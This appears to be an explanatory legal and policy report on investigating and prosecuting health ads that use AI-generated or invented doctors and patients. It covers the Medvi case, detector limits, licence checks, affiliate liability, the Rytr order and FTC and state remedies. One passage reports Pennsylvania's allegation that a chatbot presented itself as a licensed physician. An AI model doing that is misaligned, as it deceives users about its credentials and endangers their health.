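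Investigators have to interpret ad-library counts, such as those for Medvi, carefully. A search for "medvi" can return ads by the company, its affiliates and its critics, and it misses any ad that does not contain the word. Investigators cannot tell from the fall of about 44% whether Medvi, an affiliate or Meta removed the ads, or whether the remaining 2,800 were lawful. Meta's American library drops ordinary ads once they stop running, so anyone who had not saved the missing ads while they were running would probably need Meta's or Medvi's records to see them.

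When an ad has thousands of variants, it makes sense for an investigator to save the full list on one day and draw a random sample. Reviewing 400 out of 5,000 ads would estimate the share that show a supposed doctor to within about five percentage points. The investigator can then group the sampled ads by script, face and landing page to find out which have a common source. Britain's advertising regulator already automates some of its monitoring.

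The accounts behind ads deserve as much attention as the ads themselves. *Clickbait Cures*, an investigation by the research group Reset Tech that the Social Science Research Council summarises, traced the affiliate programmes behind 390 health products advertised in the EU. Health authorities had already flagged a fifth of the products. According to EU DisinfoLab, Meta and Google removed ads in this campaign but often left the accounts active, so a list of accounts may stay useful long after a list of ads is out of date.

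### Testing whether the doctor exists

An investigator who suspects that a picture of a doctor is AI-generated might first run it through a detector. These tools look for statistical traces of generated images, and they work best on the kinds of image their makers trained them on. Open-source detectors did much worse on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark built from fakes that circulated online in 2024. A standard measure of how well they separate real images from fake ones was 45% lower than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial tools did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. Both generators and detectors have changed since, so a detector's advertised accuracy means little unless someone has tested the detector on images from current generators and on the compressed copies that platforms display.

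Even a good detector wrongly flags many images when most of them are real. Suppose it catches 90% of AI-generated faces and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. If 100 of 1,000 ads have AI-generated faces, it would flag 90 ads correctly and 45 wrongly, so a third of its flags would be wrong. A detector can help people decide which ads to examine first, but its result is weak evidence by itself.

Marks left by the generator are stronger evidence. Buntz reports that Newsham found Google Gemini watermarks and garbled text in images used to promote Medvi. The hidden marks that the EU's AI Act now requires should make such evidence more common.

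In a deception case, a medical licence register is often better evidence than an AI detector. When an ad shows a doctor endorsing a product, the important claim is that a doctor recommends it. That claim is false if no such doctor exists, whether the face came from AI, a stock library or an actor. A detector can show only how the picture was made, and using AI to make one is generally lawful. Detectors matter more under New York's synthetic performer law, where the state has to prove that software created the figure.

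American doctors hold licences from individual states, so an investigator should use a national search tool and then check the relevant state board. If neither lists anyone called Albust Dongledore, the investigator can conclude that no such doctor is licensed. "Dr. Matthew Anderson" is harder to check because real doctors probably have that name. The investigator would have to compare the photograph, specialty and place of work, then contact each plausible match.

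Registers also cannot show whether a real doctor agreed to appear in marketing. Which?'s *Social media platforms are failing to block dubious health ads* describes ads on Facebook and Instagram that impersonated doctors. One real practitioner listed on Medvi's site told journalists he had no association with the company. Investigators can check consent most quickly by asking the doctor, and a signed statement from the doctor would be better evidence than any software analysis.

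Register searches can go wrong too. Buntz first reported that a physician on Medvi's site did not appear in the American Board of Emergency Medicine's records, then issued a correction because the physician was listed there. His Florida profile listed no specialty certification recognised by the state's board, so two genuine registers gave different impressions of him. An investigator should save each search, including the spelling used and the date, and let the doctor respond before alleging that a credential is false.

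### Private records and payments

Public evidence can establish that an ad is false, but it seldom shows what the seller knew or how much the ad earned. Without suing first, the FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which orders the recipient to produce documents, answer written questions or testify. If the recipient refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. State attorneys general have similar powers. In the EU, national consumer authorities can order anyone to supply information that helps trace money or identify a website's owner, and can make test purchases under a cover identity. Private claimants normally have to sue before they can obtain documents from the other side.

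| Who has the records | What to demand | What they could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Buyer of the ad, audience settings, deleted versions | Who placed it and whom it targeted |
| Seller | Sales by ad version and buyer's age, complaints, messages to affiliates | Effect on buyers, and what the seller knew |
| Affiliate network | Real names, approved scripts, commissions | Who made the ad and who allowed it |
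| AI tool maker | Account holder, prompts, dates | Who generated the doctor, and when |
| Domain registrar | Registration and billing history | Who controlled the website |
| Payment processor or bank | Account applications, refunds, transfers | Who received the money |

Audience settings need particular care in health cases, because a website may send visitors' data to a platform to find similar buyers. The FTC (2026) alleges that Hims & Hers, another telehealth seller, shared sensitive health information about consumers, and five states joined that lawsuit in November. If a seller used such data to choose who saw an ad with a fake doctor, the records would help prove that it targeted people who were ill.

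Investigators can trace a seller through payments, which are harder to disguise than faces. If they make a test purchase with a card reserved for the investigation, the statement will show a merchant's name, and the card's issuer can identify the bank that accepted the payment. They can then demand the merchant's account application from that bank. The application normally names an owner. Investigators can trace commissions from the seller to the affiliate in the same way, but this is much harder if the seller pays affiliates in cryptocurrency or through a company abroad.

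A demand also alerts its recipient to the investigation. If an authority expects a seller to move money or destroy files, it may do better to ask a court for an asset freeze before contacting the seller. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Innovative Partners, LP* (2026), a case about health plans, the FTC filed its complaint under seal, which keeps defendants from learning of a lawsuit too soon.

### Who ran medvi.io?

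The FDA letter shows why records of who controlled what matter. According to Buntz, the agency told Medvi that the site falsely suggested that Medvi itself compounded the semaglutide and tirzepatide it sold. The agency also objected to the phrase "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®", which it said falsely implied FDA approval or evaluation. It threatened seizure or an injunction if the company did not correct the violations. A warning letter gives the agency's view and is not a court finding.

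On 8 April Medvi replied that its real web address was medvi.org and that medvi.io belonged to an affiliate marketing agency with "outdated copy". It said it had immediately made the affiliate remove the material, and added, "My company MEDVi has never received a letter from the FDA."

Several facts count against this account. The FDA addressed the letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi" at a Delaware office. When Harrison Dupré and colleagues looked at medvi.io earlier, the site had no affiliate disclaimer and gave a medvi.org email address for enquiries. They asked Medvi who the affiliate was and when it had taken over the site, but Medvi did not answer. Close Concerns, a health information company, also lists Medvi among the recipients of the FDA's letters.

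None of this proves that Medvi controlled the site in December 2025. An affiliate could have copied the company's name and email address, and the FDA could have relied on what it found on the site. According to Moneywise, Gallagher claims that the marketer used the company's name without permission. That claim is hard to reconcile with the phrase "outdated copy", which suggests the text had once been acceptable. The registrar's billing records, the affiliate contract and Medvi's commission payments would probably resolve the question.

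Whether Medvi received the letter is a separate issue. The letter was one of 30 that the FDA sent to telehealth companies on 20 February and published on 3 March, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding*. The FDA emailed another letter from that batch, *Viv Health, Inc. dba VIV RX MARCS-CMS 721818* (2026), and requested a receipt. If the agency sent Medvi's letter the same way, its mail records may show whether anybody opened it. Even if Medvi missed the email, it could have known about the letter, which had been public for five weeks when the company denied receiving one.

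### When a seller is liable for its affiliates

A seller may be liable for misleading claims made by its affiliates. American courts apply ordinary agency law, which makes a business responsible for misleading statements by people it authorised to sell for it, even if they are independent contractors. The FTC's endorsement guides also advise advertisers to instruct and monitor the people they pay to promote a product.

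In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), a federal appeals court in New York extended responsibility to the companies between seller and affiliate. LeadClick ran a network of affiliates for LeanSpa, a seller of weight-loss products. Some affiliates built fake news sites where invented reporters described their own success with the products. LeadClick argued that it had not created the sites, but the court held that a company is liable if it knows of the deception and either takes part in it directly or has authority to control the deceptive content. LeadClick had recruited and paid the affiliates, sometimes asked for changes to their pages, and bought advertising space on real news sites to send readers to the fake ones. The court upheld an order to pay $11.9 million, under a power to award money that the Supreme Court removed in 2021.

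Knowledge without participation or control would not have been enough. For a seller like Medvi, an investigator would look for evidence that the company approved scripts, had the right to reject ads, and kept paying commissions after complaints. The company said on 8 April that it had only "recently" become aware of ads with potentially AI-generated practitioners. But its website carried the disclaimer about AI doctors by early April, and on 3 April Gallagher publicly compared such images to ordinary stock photographs. Copies of the disclaimer with earlier dates could show how long the company had expected these ads.

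Medvi's best defence would be evidence that it found and dropped offending affiliates before journalists contacted it. A contract that bans fake doctors would support that defence only if the company enforced it. If affiliates really account for about 30% of the advertising, their conduct cannot explain any fake doctors in the other 70%.

### Owners, related companies, suppliers and processors

An owner is not personally liable just for owning the company. To obtain an order against an individual, the FTC must show that he took part in the deception or had authority to control it. To recover money, it has generally also had to show that he knew of the deception, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or suspected fraud and deliberately avoided finding out. Control is usually easy to prove in a two-person company, so a dispute would centre on knowledge. The FTC named both principals of NextMed,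 another seller of weight-loss programmes, in a complaint that alleged fake testimonials. Its final order binds them as well as the company, so they cannot escape it by resuming the same business under a new name.

When several companies operate as one, courts can treat them as a common enterprise and hold each liable for what the others did. Courts look for shared owners, offices, staff and advertising, and for money that moves between the companies without a business reason. No single sign is decisive. A shared address is weak evidence because thousands of unrelated firms may use the same registration agent. A bank account used to pay every company's bills is much stronger evidence.

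A white-label supplier is not liable for an ad merely because it made the product, but it can be if it also supplies the deception. In *Winsted Hosiery*, a 1922 Supreme Court case, a manufacturer sold clothing falsely labelled "wool" to retailers who knew the labels were false. It was still liable because it had given them the means to deceive shoppers. A factory that prints "clinically proven" on capsules without evidence is in much the same position, as is a telehealth supplier that gives its clients a website template with false claims. A telehealth supplier that only employs the doctors who write prescriptions is harder to hold liable, unless it knows how the storefront is attracting patients. In a private lawsuit over tablets sold through Medvi, the defendants are two of its suppliers and not Medvi.

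The case against a payment processor normally depends on warning signs that it ignored. Many buyers may demand chargebacks (refunds forced through their bank), or a seller may spread its sales over several accounts to hide the number of chargebacks. If a processor keeps such a client, the FTC can argue that the processor's conduct is unfair because it causes losses that buyers cannot avoid. When the seller uses telemarketing, an FTC rule also bans substantial help from anyone who knows about certain violations or deliberately avoids knowing. Processing an ordinary volume of payments for a seller with few complaints would not meet either test. Processors are therefore hard to pursue over fake-doctor ads for a real product, since satisfied buyers do not ask for their money back.

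### AI tool makers and the Rytr case

*Winsted Hosiery* also underlies the FTC's one major attempt to hold an AI tool maker responsible for fake testimonials. Rytr sold a writing assistant with more than 40 functions, including one for reviews and testimonials. A user entered a few keywords or a product title, and the software wrote a review. Users could generate unlimited reviews for $29 a month.

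In 2024 the FTC, then under a Democratic majority, alleged that Rytr's software wrote reviews with specific details the user had not supplied, so the reviews would almost certainly be false if anyone published them. It accused Rytr of providing the "means and instrumentalities" of deception and of an unfair practice. Some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the review-writing function.

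Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the complaint did not identify any published review, let alone a false one. The tool had an honest use, since a real customer could ask for a draft and correct it. He argued that if possible misuse were enough for liability, the makers of pencils and printers would be liable too. He accepted that a supplier of a useful tool could break the law, but only if it knew or had reason to know that a particular customer would use it to deceive. His example was *Waltham Watch*, in which a clockmaker licensed its famous name to a company it knew was misleading buyers.

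Ferguson later became chairman, and in December 2025 the FTC voted 2–0 to cancel the settlement, with Rytr's consent. The *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites the AI Action Plan, in which the Trump administration told the agency to review past orders that burden AI innovation. The commissioners also concluded that the complaint had never described a violation. They said its unfairness claim lacked evidence of substantial injury and did not account for the tool's benefits.

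Under the order, a supplier can still be liable in at least three cases: if it writes the deceptive marketing material itself, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. Hinch Newman, a law firm, suggests that the decision may have significantly limited the theory of supplier liability. But the decision does not bind courts, and a later commission could take another view. Hogan Lovells expects that states may bring more of these cases under their own laws.

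The dissent was right that, without a single published review, the FTC could not show that anyone had been exposed to a lie. The ban on the whole function also stopped honest users. The dissent was less convincing about what Rytr had reason to know. Few genuine customers need thousands of reviews. An agency might draft text for many clients, but a provider that sees such volumes has reason to ask about them. If volume has no bearing on liability, a tool maker is legally safer not checking how its tool is used.

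In cases involving AI-generated doctors, the surviving theory would rarely apply to the maker of a general video generator like Veo 3. An avatar company would be more exposed if it received a complaint identifying a customer's fake cardiologist, checked the account, and kept producing new versions. A company that sold ready-made doctor testimonials for supplements, with invented results, would be writing the deceptive material itself. An investigator who may want to pursue the tool maker should therefore send it a specific notice that includes the ad and, if known, the account, and keep proof of delivery.

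### How an investigation fails

Suppose an investigator sees an ad featuring a fake cardiologist on Monday, takes one screenshot and reports the ad. The platform removes it on Tuesday, and by Wednesday the landing page shows a different product. The screenshot proves that the picture existed, but not what the doctor said, what the viewer could buy or which affiliate would have earned the commission. A private buyer with only this evidence may have no case. The platform may still have the video, but the investigator now needs legal power to get it and must ask before the platform deletes its copy.

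Another investigation may have good evidence but get no further than a name. The seller may produce a contract in which an affiliate promises to obey the law and accepts all blame. The affiliate may then turn out to be a company with a rented mailbox, and the Facebook page may have belonged to a musician before someone took it over. Even official letters can contain few identifying details. The FDA's *Join Josie MARCS-CMS 717986* (2026) gives only an email address and "United States" for its recipient. The FDA's *Zeuss LLC dba Zeuss MARCS-CMS 717985* (2026) lists the company's address as the Corporation Trust Center in Wilmington, Delaware, which a vast number of companies use as their registration address.

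The contract determines what the seller and the affiliate owe each other, but it does not bind the authority. Instead of spending months investigating the mailbox, an investigator can return to the seller and ask how it recruited the affiliate, what it approved and where it sent the commission. If the seller paid someone for thousands of sales and kept no record of who it was, that could be evidence that the seller chose not to know. The investigation is in serious trouble only if the seller is as hard to find as the affiliate or has already spent the money.

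## Government action in the United States

The FTC can often get a court to stop a deceptive ad within weeks. Getting buyers' money back is harder. Since 2021, the agency has been able to seek refunds directly only when the seller also broke a specific rule or statute. States are freer to seek money, but each mostly protects its own residents.

### Choosing a procedure

An investigator could consider the options roughly in this order:

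1. If the seller may hide its money or is causing serious harm, ask a federal court for a temporary order and an asset freeze before contacting the seller.
2. If the ad includes a fake customer, a false link to a government body or company, or a subscription with hidden terms, add a claim under the rule or statute that covers it.
3. If no rule fits, start an administrative case, and sue for refunds afterwards if the deception was plainly dishonest.
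4. If federal law offers too little money, ask a state attorney general to join the case or bring another.
5. If the seller is easy to find and likely to fix the ad when asked, send a warning letter.

| Procedure | Speed | What the authority must prove | Money available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | Days or weeks | Nothing formally | None |
| FTC administrative order | Months if the seller settles, years if it fights | Deception or unfairness | None directly, but a settling seller may agree to pay |
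| Federal injunction under Section 13(b) | Days or weeks for a temporary order | For a temporary order, that it is likely to win and that the order serves the public | None |
| Federal case under a specific rule | As fast as an injunction if the FTC files both together; longer for the money | A breach of the rule, plus knowledge for penalties | Refunds and civil penalties |
| State case | Varies by state | The state's own test | Usually refunds and civil penalties |

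A warning letter takes little effort and is sometimes enough. According to *Seeing Stars* (Dudukovich, 2026), the FTC sent letters about fake reviews to ten unnamed companies in December 2025. A letter can also help a later case. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) sets out what the reviews rule prohibits and mentions civil penalties, so a recipient that carried on could hardly claim not to know the rule. But a letter also gives a dishonest seller time to move its money.

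In an administrative case, the FTC files a complaint before its own judge, and a company that loses can appeal to the commissioners and then to a court. If the company settles, the case can end fairly quickly. The telehealth seller NextMed agreed to an order in July 2025 that became final in December. POM Wonderful contested its case, and more than four years passed between the FTC's complaint in 2010 and the appeals court's ruling in 2015.

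Federal courts can act much faster when the FTC asks for an injunction. Mondaq's *FTC Updates* (2026) reports that the agency filed a sealed complaint in January 2026 against 12 defendants over the telemarketing of health plans, and that by 15 January the court had barred them from misrepresenting the plans. A court can also appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of a business. This happened in an FTC case over a scheme to sell AI-run online shops.

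### Why refunds became harder to win

Scott Tucker ran online payday lenders that seemed to offer a $300 loan for a single repayment of $390. The fine print renewed the loan automatically, and a borrower who missed this term could end up paying $975. A federal court ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency go straight to court for an injunction. In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the section does not authorize courts to order such payments.

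The Court reasoned that Section 13(b) mentions only injunctions, which prevent future harm, whereas refunds make up for past harm. It also pointed to Section 19, enacted two years later, which expressly allows refunds but attaches conditions. The Court reasoned that Congress was unlikely to have set those conditions if the FTC could already get the same money without meeting them.

The ruling took away the FTC's usual way of recovering money, which was to sue in federal court. In fiscal year 2019, the agency filed 49 complaints in federal court and obtained orders there worth $723.2 million in redress or surrendered profits. It issued only 21 new administrative complaints that year.

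Section 19, as reproduced by FindLaw, now gives the FTC two ways to recover money. One applies when a seller breaks an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices. The agency can sue within three years of the violation, and the court can order refunds, damages or the cancellation of contracts, but not punitive damages.

If the seller broke no rule, the FTC must win a final administrative order before it can sue for refunds. It has to start the administrative case within three years of the deceptive practice and sue within one year of the order becoming final. It must also convince the court that a reasonable person would have known the practice was "dishonest or fraudulent".

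That extra test should rarely protect a seller who invented a cardiologist, since anyone would know this was dishonest. It would better protect a company that misread a weak study and honestly believed its supplement worked. For fake-doctor ads, the main obstacle is probably delay, because a small seller could spend its revenue long before the FTC finished two separate cases.

The ruling also affected asset freezes, which preserve money for a later award. If the FTC can win only an injunction, a court has little reason to freeze assets. In *FTC v. Simple Health Plans* (2023), a federal appeals court in Atlanta upheld a freeze because the agency had also alleged violations of its telemarketing rule, for which Section 19 allows refunds. Alleging a rule violation can therefore help the FTC secure a freeze in the first week of a case, years before any refund.

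### Refund totals and the bills to reverse the ruling

The FTC returned $11.2 billion to consumers in the five years before *AMG* and $2 billion in the five years after, according to Senator Ben Ray Luján's *Luján, Cantwell, Colleagues Reintroduce Legislation to Restore FTC Authority*. The senators who want to reverse the ruling attribute the drop to it. The comparison is misleading because the earlier total almost certainly includes more than $9.5 billion that Volkswagen repaid to buyers of its "clean diesel" cars. Excluding that case, the FTC returned about $1.7 billion before the ruling, slightly less than afterwards.

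The later figure is also uncertain. *FTC Oversight Hearing* (VanDruff and Cahill, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, at a Senate hearing in April 2026, credited the FTC with returning $3.2 billion in a single year. A five-year total of $2 billion cannot include that amount, so the two figures must cover different things. Cruz may have included money that companies had agreed to repay customers directly, such as the $1.5 billion that Amazon promised to Prime subscribers in 2025.

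Individual cases are better evidence of what the ruling costs consumers. Mark Meador, one of the FTC's two commissioners, told the same hearing about a case involving intimate images shared without consent. The agency won an injunction but could not obtain compensation for the victims, which Meador said would have been millions of dollars.

Two bills in Congress would restore refunds under Section 13(b). Senators introduced the Consumer Protection Remedies Act in April 2026, and House members reintroduced the Consumer Protection and Recovery Act in July. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. Democrats and one independent announced the bills, but both FTC commissioners, who are Republicans, also want Congress to act. An earlier version of the House bill passed the House after the ruling with support from both parties, according to Representative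 Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Menendez, Clarke Reintroduce Legislation to Restore FTC Authority* (2026).

The Senate bill would let courts order refunds and make sellers give up illegal profits going back ten years. According to Congress.wiki's *Consumer Protection Remedies Act of 2026* (2026), it would apply only to cases that begin after it becomes law. It would also confirm that the FTC can sue over conduct that has already stopped. This would help against sellers who withdraw an ad once an investigator contacts them, since Section 13(b) refers to someone who "is violating, or is about to violate" the law.

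Business groups have objected to restoring the power without limits. Heather, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, asked for a clear time limit, limits on monetary relief and other safeguards. The Chamber also wanted Congress to keep Section 19's dishonesty test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), while several witnesses at a congressional hearing said that omitting it would give the FTC necessary flexibility. TechFreedom's *SCOTUS Restores Due Process at the FTC* argues that the slower procedure protects defendants because the agency can stop a practice quickly but must go through a more rigorous process before it takes any money.

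The Senate bill's ten-year limit partly addresses the first objection, although it is more than three times as long as Section 19 allows. Whether to require proof of dishonesty is a harder question, because "deceptive" covers honest mistakes as well as fraud, and a company that loses a close argument about clinical evidence could owe years of revenue. The requirement would do little to hinder cases about invented people. Congress could keep it and drop the requirement for a separate administrative case. The FTC could then recover money quickly from the makers of fake doctors, while a company that made an honest mistake about its evidence would be protected.

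### Rules that cover parts of an AI-generated ad

Until Congress acts, the FTC needs to find something in the ad or at the checkout that breaks a specific rule. Three laws are the most useful for this.

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) bans reviews and testimonials that misrepresent that the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. When the FTC announced the rule, it said the ban covers AI-generated reviews attributed to people who do not exist. Dudukovich explains that the rule also covers paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, hiding an employee's link to the company, disguising a company's own website as an independent review site, suppressing bad reviews, and trading in fake followers or likes.

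The impersonation rule, in force since 2024, bans posing as a government body or a business, or falsely claiming its endorsement. The 2010 Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) covers online subscriptions that continue until the buyer cancels. It requires sellers to clearly disclose the main terms before taking payment details, get the buyer's informed consent and provide a simple way to cancel. Breaking ROSCA counts as breaking an FTC rule, so it leads to the same refunds and penalties. Amazon's refunds to Prime subscribers came from a ROSCA case.

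| Element of the ad or checkout | Relevant law | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-generated patient says the pills cured her | Reviews rule | Yes, if viewers would take her for a real customer |
| AI-written five-star reviews from invented buyers | Reviews rule | Yes |
| An invented cardiologist recommends the pills | Reviews rule | Probably not, unless he says he has used them |
| A deepfake of a famous doctor says he takes the pills | Reviews rule | Probably, as a false celebrity testimonial |
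| The ad falsely says that a real hospital or the FDA endorses the pills | Impersonation rule | Yes |
| A deepfake shows a little-known real doctor | Impersonation rule | Not by itself, because the rule protects organisations |
| A "free trial" turns into a subscription without clear notice | ROSCA | Yes |
| The ad says the pills melt fat, without evidence | None of the three | Only the general ban on deception applies |

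The reviews rule fits an AI-generated patient very well. An executive of the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, pointed out that an avatar cannot have used a product, as MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) reports. The rule fits an invented doctor much less well because it concerns consumers and celebrities who claim to have used a product, not experts who recommend one. A seller could therefore remove the patient, keep the doctor and face much less risk of a federal order to pay money, even though the doctor might be more persuasive.

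The FTC could close this gap by adding fake experts to the reviews rule. In 2024 it proposed extending the impersonation rule to individuals, but it does not appear to have done so, and that change would protect only real doctors. In September 2026 it asked for comments on a different update to the impersonation rule, which, according to Newsroom America, concerns ad-optimisation practices that may help impersonation scams spread.

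As of December 2026, the maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, the amount in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). It normally rises with inflation each January, but the government cancelled the 2026 increases because a shutdown had prevented it from publishing October 2025 price data (Federal Maritime Commission, *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties*, 2026).

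To win a penalty for a broken rule, the government must show that the seller knew it was breaking the rule or that this should have been obvious. The court must then consider how much the seller was to blame, its record and its ability to pay, so the penalty may be lower than the maximum. The FTC normally refers penalty cases to the Justice Department, which adds a step. In May 2026 the department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly advertised fictitious local repair businesses and posted five-star reviews of them.

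Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* describes another way to obtain penalties without a rule. The FTC can send a company a notice listing practices that the agency found unlawful in earlier contested cases. If the company then knowingly engages in one of those practices, it can owe a penalty for each violation. In 2021 and 2023 the FTC sent such notices to hundreds of companies about endorsements and health claims, so the penalties could apply to ads that use a fake doctor. But this method produces no refunds, and it is of little use against a new seller who never received a notice.

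### The FTC's cases so far

The FTC does not appear to have brought a case centred on AI-generated people in ads. Its closest cases concern older forms of the same deception or false claims about AI products.

NextMed sold memberships to people seeking GLP-1 weight-loss drugs. Foley's *Health Care Marketing Enforcement* describes ads that offered the first month for "only $79" and allegedly failed to disclose the cost of the medicine. According to the complaint, NextMed also used before-and-after photographs of people who were not members and published testimonials by employees, relatives and paid outsiders. Mondaq's *FTC Settles with NextMed over Deceptive Pricing* adds that the company allegedly offered customers refunds or gift cards to change or remove bad reviews.

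NextMed also claimed that its users lost an average of 53 pounds, or 23% of their body weight. According to Kelley Drye's *The FTC Takes a ShOt at Telehealth Program for Allegedly Deceptive Pricing*, the FTC alleged that the company did not track its members' weight or know their starting weights. That is a much easier case than one about clinical trials, because a company without weight records cannot have calculated its users' average weight loss.

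NextMed agreed to pay $150,000. An administrative order cannot force a company to give refunds, but companies often agree to pay in a settlement to avoid a second lawsuit. A company in a case about AI-generated patients could settle the same way.

The FTC's case against TruHeight is even closer to AI-generated marketing. TruHeight sold supplements that supposedly made children and teenagers taller. The FTC alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website. It also alleged that bots ran fake profiles, presented as real users, that posted software-generated comments on the company's Facebook and Instagram pages. The agency charged TruHeight under the reviews rule as well as the FTC Act, in one of the first cases to use the rule.

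The final order, from August 2026, includes a $4 million judgment against TruHeight and its two principals, but they must pay only $750,000 because they could not afford the rest. It also bars them from misrepresenting that a reviewer exists, and that wording would cover an AI-generated customer in a future ad.

The FTC sued Hims & Hers in July 2026 over allegedly deceptive and unlawful privacy practices. Five states joined as co-plaintiffs when the FTC amended its complaint on 10 November. The case will not determine when using an AI-generated doctor is unlawful.

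Operation AI Comply, a group of cases that the FTC announced in September 2024, has limited relevance to AI-generated marketing. Benesch sorts the cases into three types. In the first, sellers promised large incomes from AI-run online shops. In the second, DoNotPay advertised its service as a robot lawyer without testing it against human lawyers. Only the third, the case against Rytr, involved software that could produce fake testimonials, and the FTC later cancelled its order in that case.

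Later cases have been of the first two types. DLA Piper (2026) counts three between April 2025 and early 2026, against Workado, Air AI and Growth Cave. Growth Cave said its AI software would automate nearly all the work of running an online course, but the FTC alleged that users had to upload ads, set appointments and write messages themselves.

In a more recent case, Cox Media Group and two other firms sold businesses an advertising service called "Active Listening", which supposedly used AI to pick up people's conversations. The FTC (2026) alleged that their claims about the service were false, and the three firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000. Cox owes $880,000 of that and the others $25,000 each (Rijo, 2026, *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*). The order lasts 20 years, and each breach can bring a civil penalty.

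At the April hearing, Cruz complained about "multi-decade orders" that go far beyond correcting the alleged offence. For an established company, 20 years of paperwork over one discontinued service may well be excessive. A long order makes more sense against people who invent customers, because they can start again under another brand. The order then lets the FTC seek penalties without finding a new rule that they have broken.

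Ads that use AI-generated people can be unlawful even though there has been no case about them. The FTC's commissioners say the agency is not a general regulator of AI but will enforce existing law against fraud and misrepresentation. A testimonial from an invented patient breaks the reviews rule whether an employee or a video generator created the patient. The agency may be investigating such cases, or it may see little reason to emphasise AI in a complaint when it can just allege that the customer does not exist.

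### What states can do

The *AMG* ruling interprets a federal statute and does not limit state consumer laws. A state attorney general can usually ask a court for refunds and civil penalties in the same lawsuit, even if the seller has broken no specific rule and has never received an order. This makes states particularly important for ads that use only an invented doctor, which the federal rules cover least well.

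The FTC and Maryland sued Lindsay Automotive Group, a chain of car dealers, alleging that it advertised low prices and then overcharged customers. According to the FTC's Senate testimony, more than $75 million in charges may be eligible for refunds, and Maryland will administer the refunds and the civil penalty. The commissioners used the case to explain why Congress should restore the FTC's own power to obtain refunds.

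States can also use laws that have no FTC equivalent. Some of these laws increase the penalty when the victim is older or disabled, and New York can require a label on a synthetic performer. States can also use their medical licensing laws. Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, a chatbot company, alleging that its system presented itself as a licensed physician and discussed medical matters with users. McDermott's *Character flaw* describes the suit as the first enforcement action to allege that a chatbot practised medicine without a licence.

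If the theory succeeds, a state could try it against a supplement seller whose AI-generated doctor answers customers' questions about their symptoms. It would be harder to apply to a recorded ad, because a doctor who only recommends capsules is not examining or advising a particular person. A state law against falsely claiming to be a doctor might fit better, though a court would have to decide whether the seller makes that claim by showing an avatar in a white coat.

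State officials have also spoken more directly than the FTC about AI-generated people. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote to Meta about weight-loss ads. Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday said that using AI to fabricate "images, spokespeople, and medical claims" made the ads particularly dangerous, according to his office's *AG Sunday Leads Bipartisan Coalition Urging Meta to Crack Down*. Mintz's *Old New and Unknown Consumer Protection Enforcement* (2026) reports that Connecticut sent cease-and-desist letters that same month to weight-loss spas over allegedly misleading marketing of GLP-1 drugs. Such letters can work quickly against a local clinic, but a seller in another state may ignore them.

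The main weakness of state action is that a state can usually recover money only for its own residents, and 50 separate cases against one supplement company would duplicate much of the work. Coalitions of states solve part of this problem, but they take time to form, and each state must still apply its own definitions and time limits. A joint case with the FTC is often better because the federal court can stop the ads nationwide while the states add their own remedies.

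### FDA letters to telehealth companies

The FDA began policing drug advertising much more actively in September 2025, when President Trump directed the government to enforce the existing rules more strictly. The agency said it was sending thousands of letters telling drug companies to remove misleading ads, and about 100 cease-and-desist letters. It also said it was using AI to find ads that broke the rules.

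That month the FDA published dozens of warning letters about compounded GLP-1 drugs. In one, to Hims & Hers, the FDA said the company's website implied that its compounded semaglutide was the same as an approved drug. The batch that included the disputed letter to Medvi followed in February 2026.

An FDA warning letter normally gives the company 15 working days to explain how it will fix the problem. If the company does not, the government can ask a court to seize the drugs or stop their sale, which is a serious threat to a company whose business depends on one medicine. The FDA does not have to show that any buyer lost money, but the letter itself does not get buyers a refund.

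These letters concern how a seller describes its drug, so the seller can correct the description and keep the testimonials from AI-generated patients. An investigator should therefore send the testimonials to the FTC or a state without waiting for the FDA to finish.

### One seller under each procedure

Suppose a company has used AI-generated ads for just under four years to sell joint pills that do nothing. It has received 50,000 orders at $100 each, or $5 million. The first $1 million came in more than three years before the authorities act, and the other $4 million came in after that.

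Ads in which an AI-generated patient described her recovery brought in $2.4 million of the company's recent sales. Ads with only an invented doctor brought in the other $1.6 million, including $600,000 from subscription renewals that buyers had not knowingly accepted. The company made 100 versions of the patient ad. A fifth of all orders came from California.

| Procedure | Maximum refunds | Maximum civil penalties |
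|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | None | None |
| Section 13(b) injunction alone | None | None |
| Administrative order, then Section 19 | $4 million | None for the original ads |
| Federal case under the reviews rule and ROSCA | $2.4 million + $600,000 = $3 million | 100 × $53,088 = about $5.3 million, if each version of the patient ad is one violation |
| California case | 10,000 × $100 = $1 million | 10,000 × $2,500 = $25 million, if each order is one violation |
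| Section 13(b) under the Senate bill | $5 million | None |

The administrative procedure has a higher maximum than the rule-based case because it also covers the $1 million from buyers who saw only the doctor and chose to order. But the FTC would have to win twice and prove dishonesty to get it. In theory, the penalty under the rules could also be far higher, because a court could count each of the 6,000 unwanted renewals as a separate ROSCA violation. The maximum for those alone would then be about $318.5 million, though no court would expect this company to pay that much.

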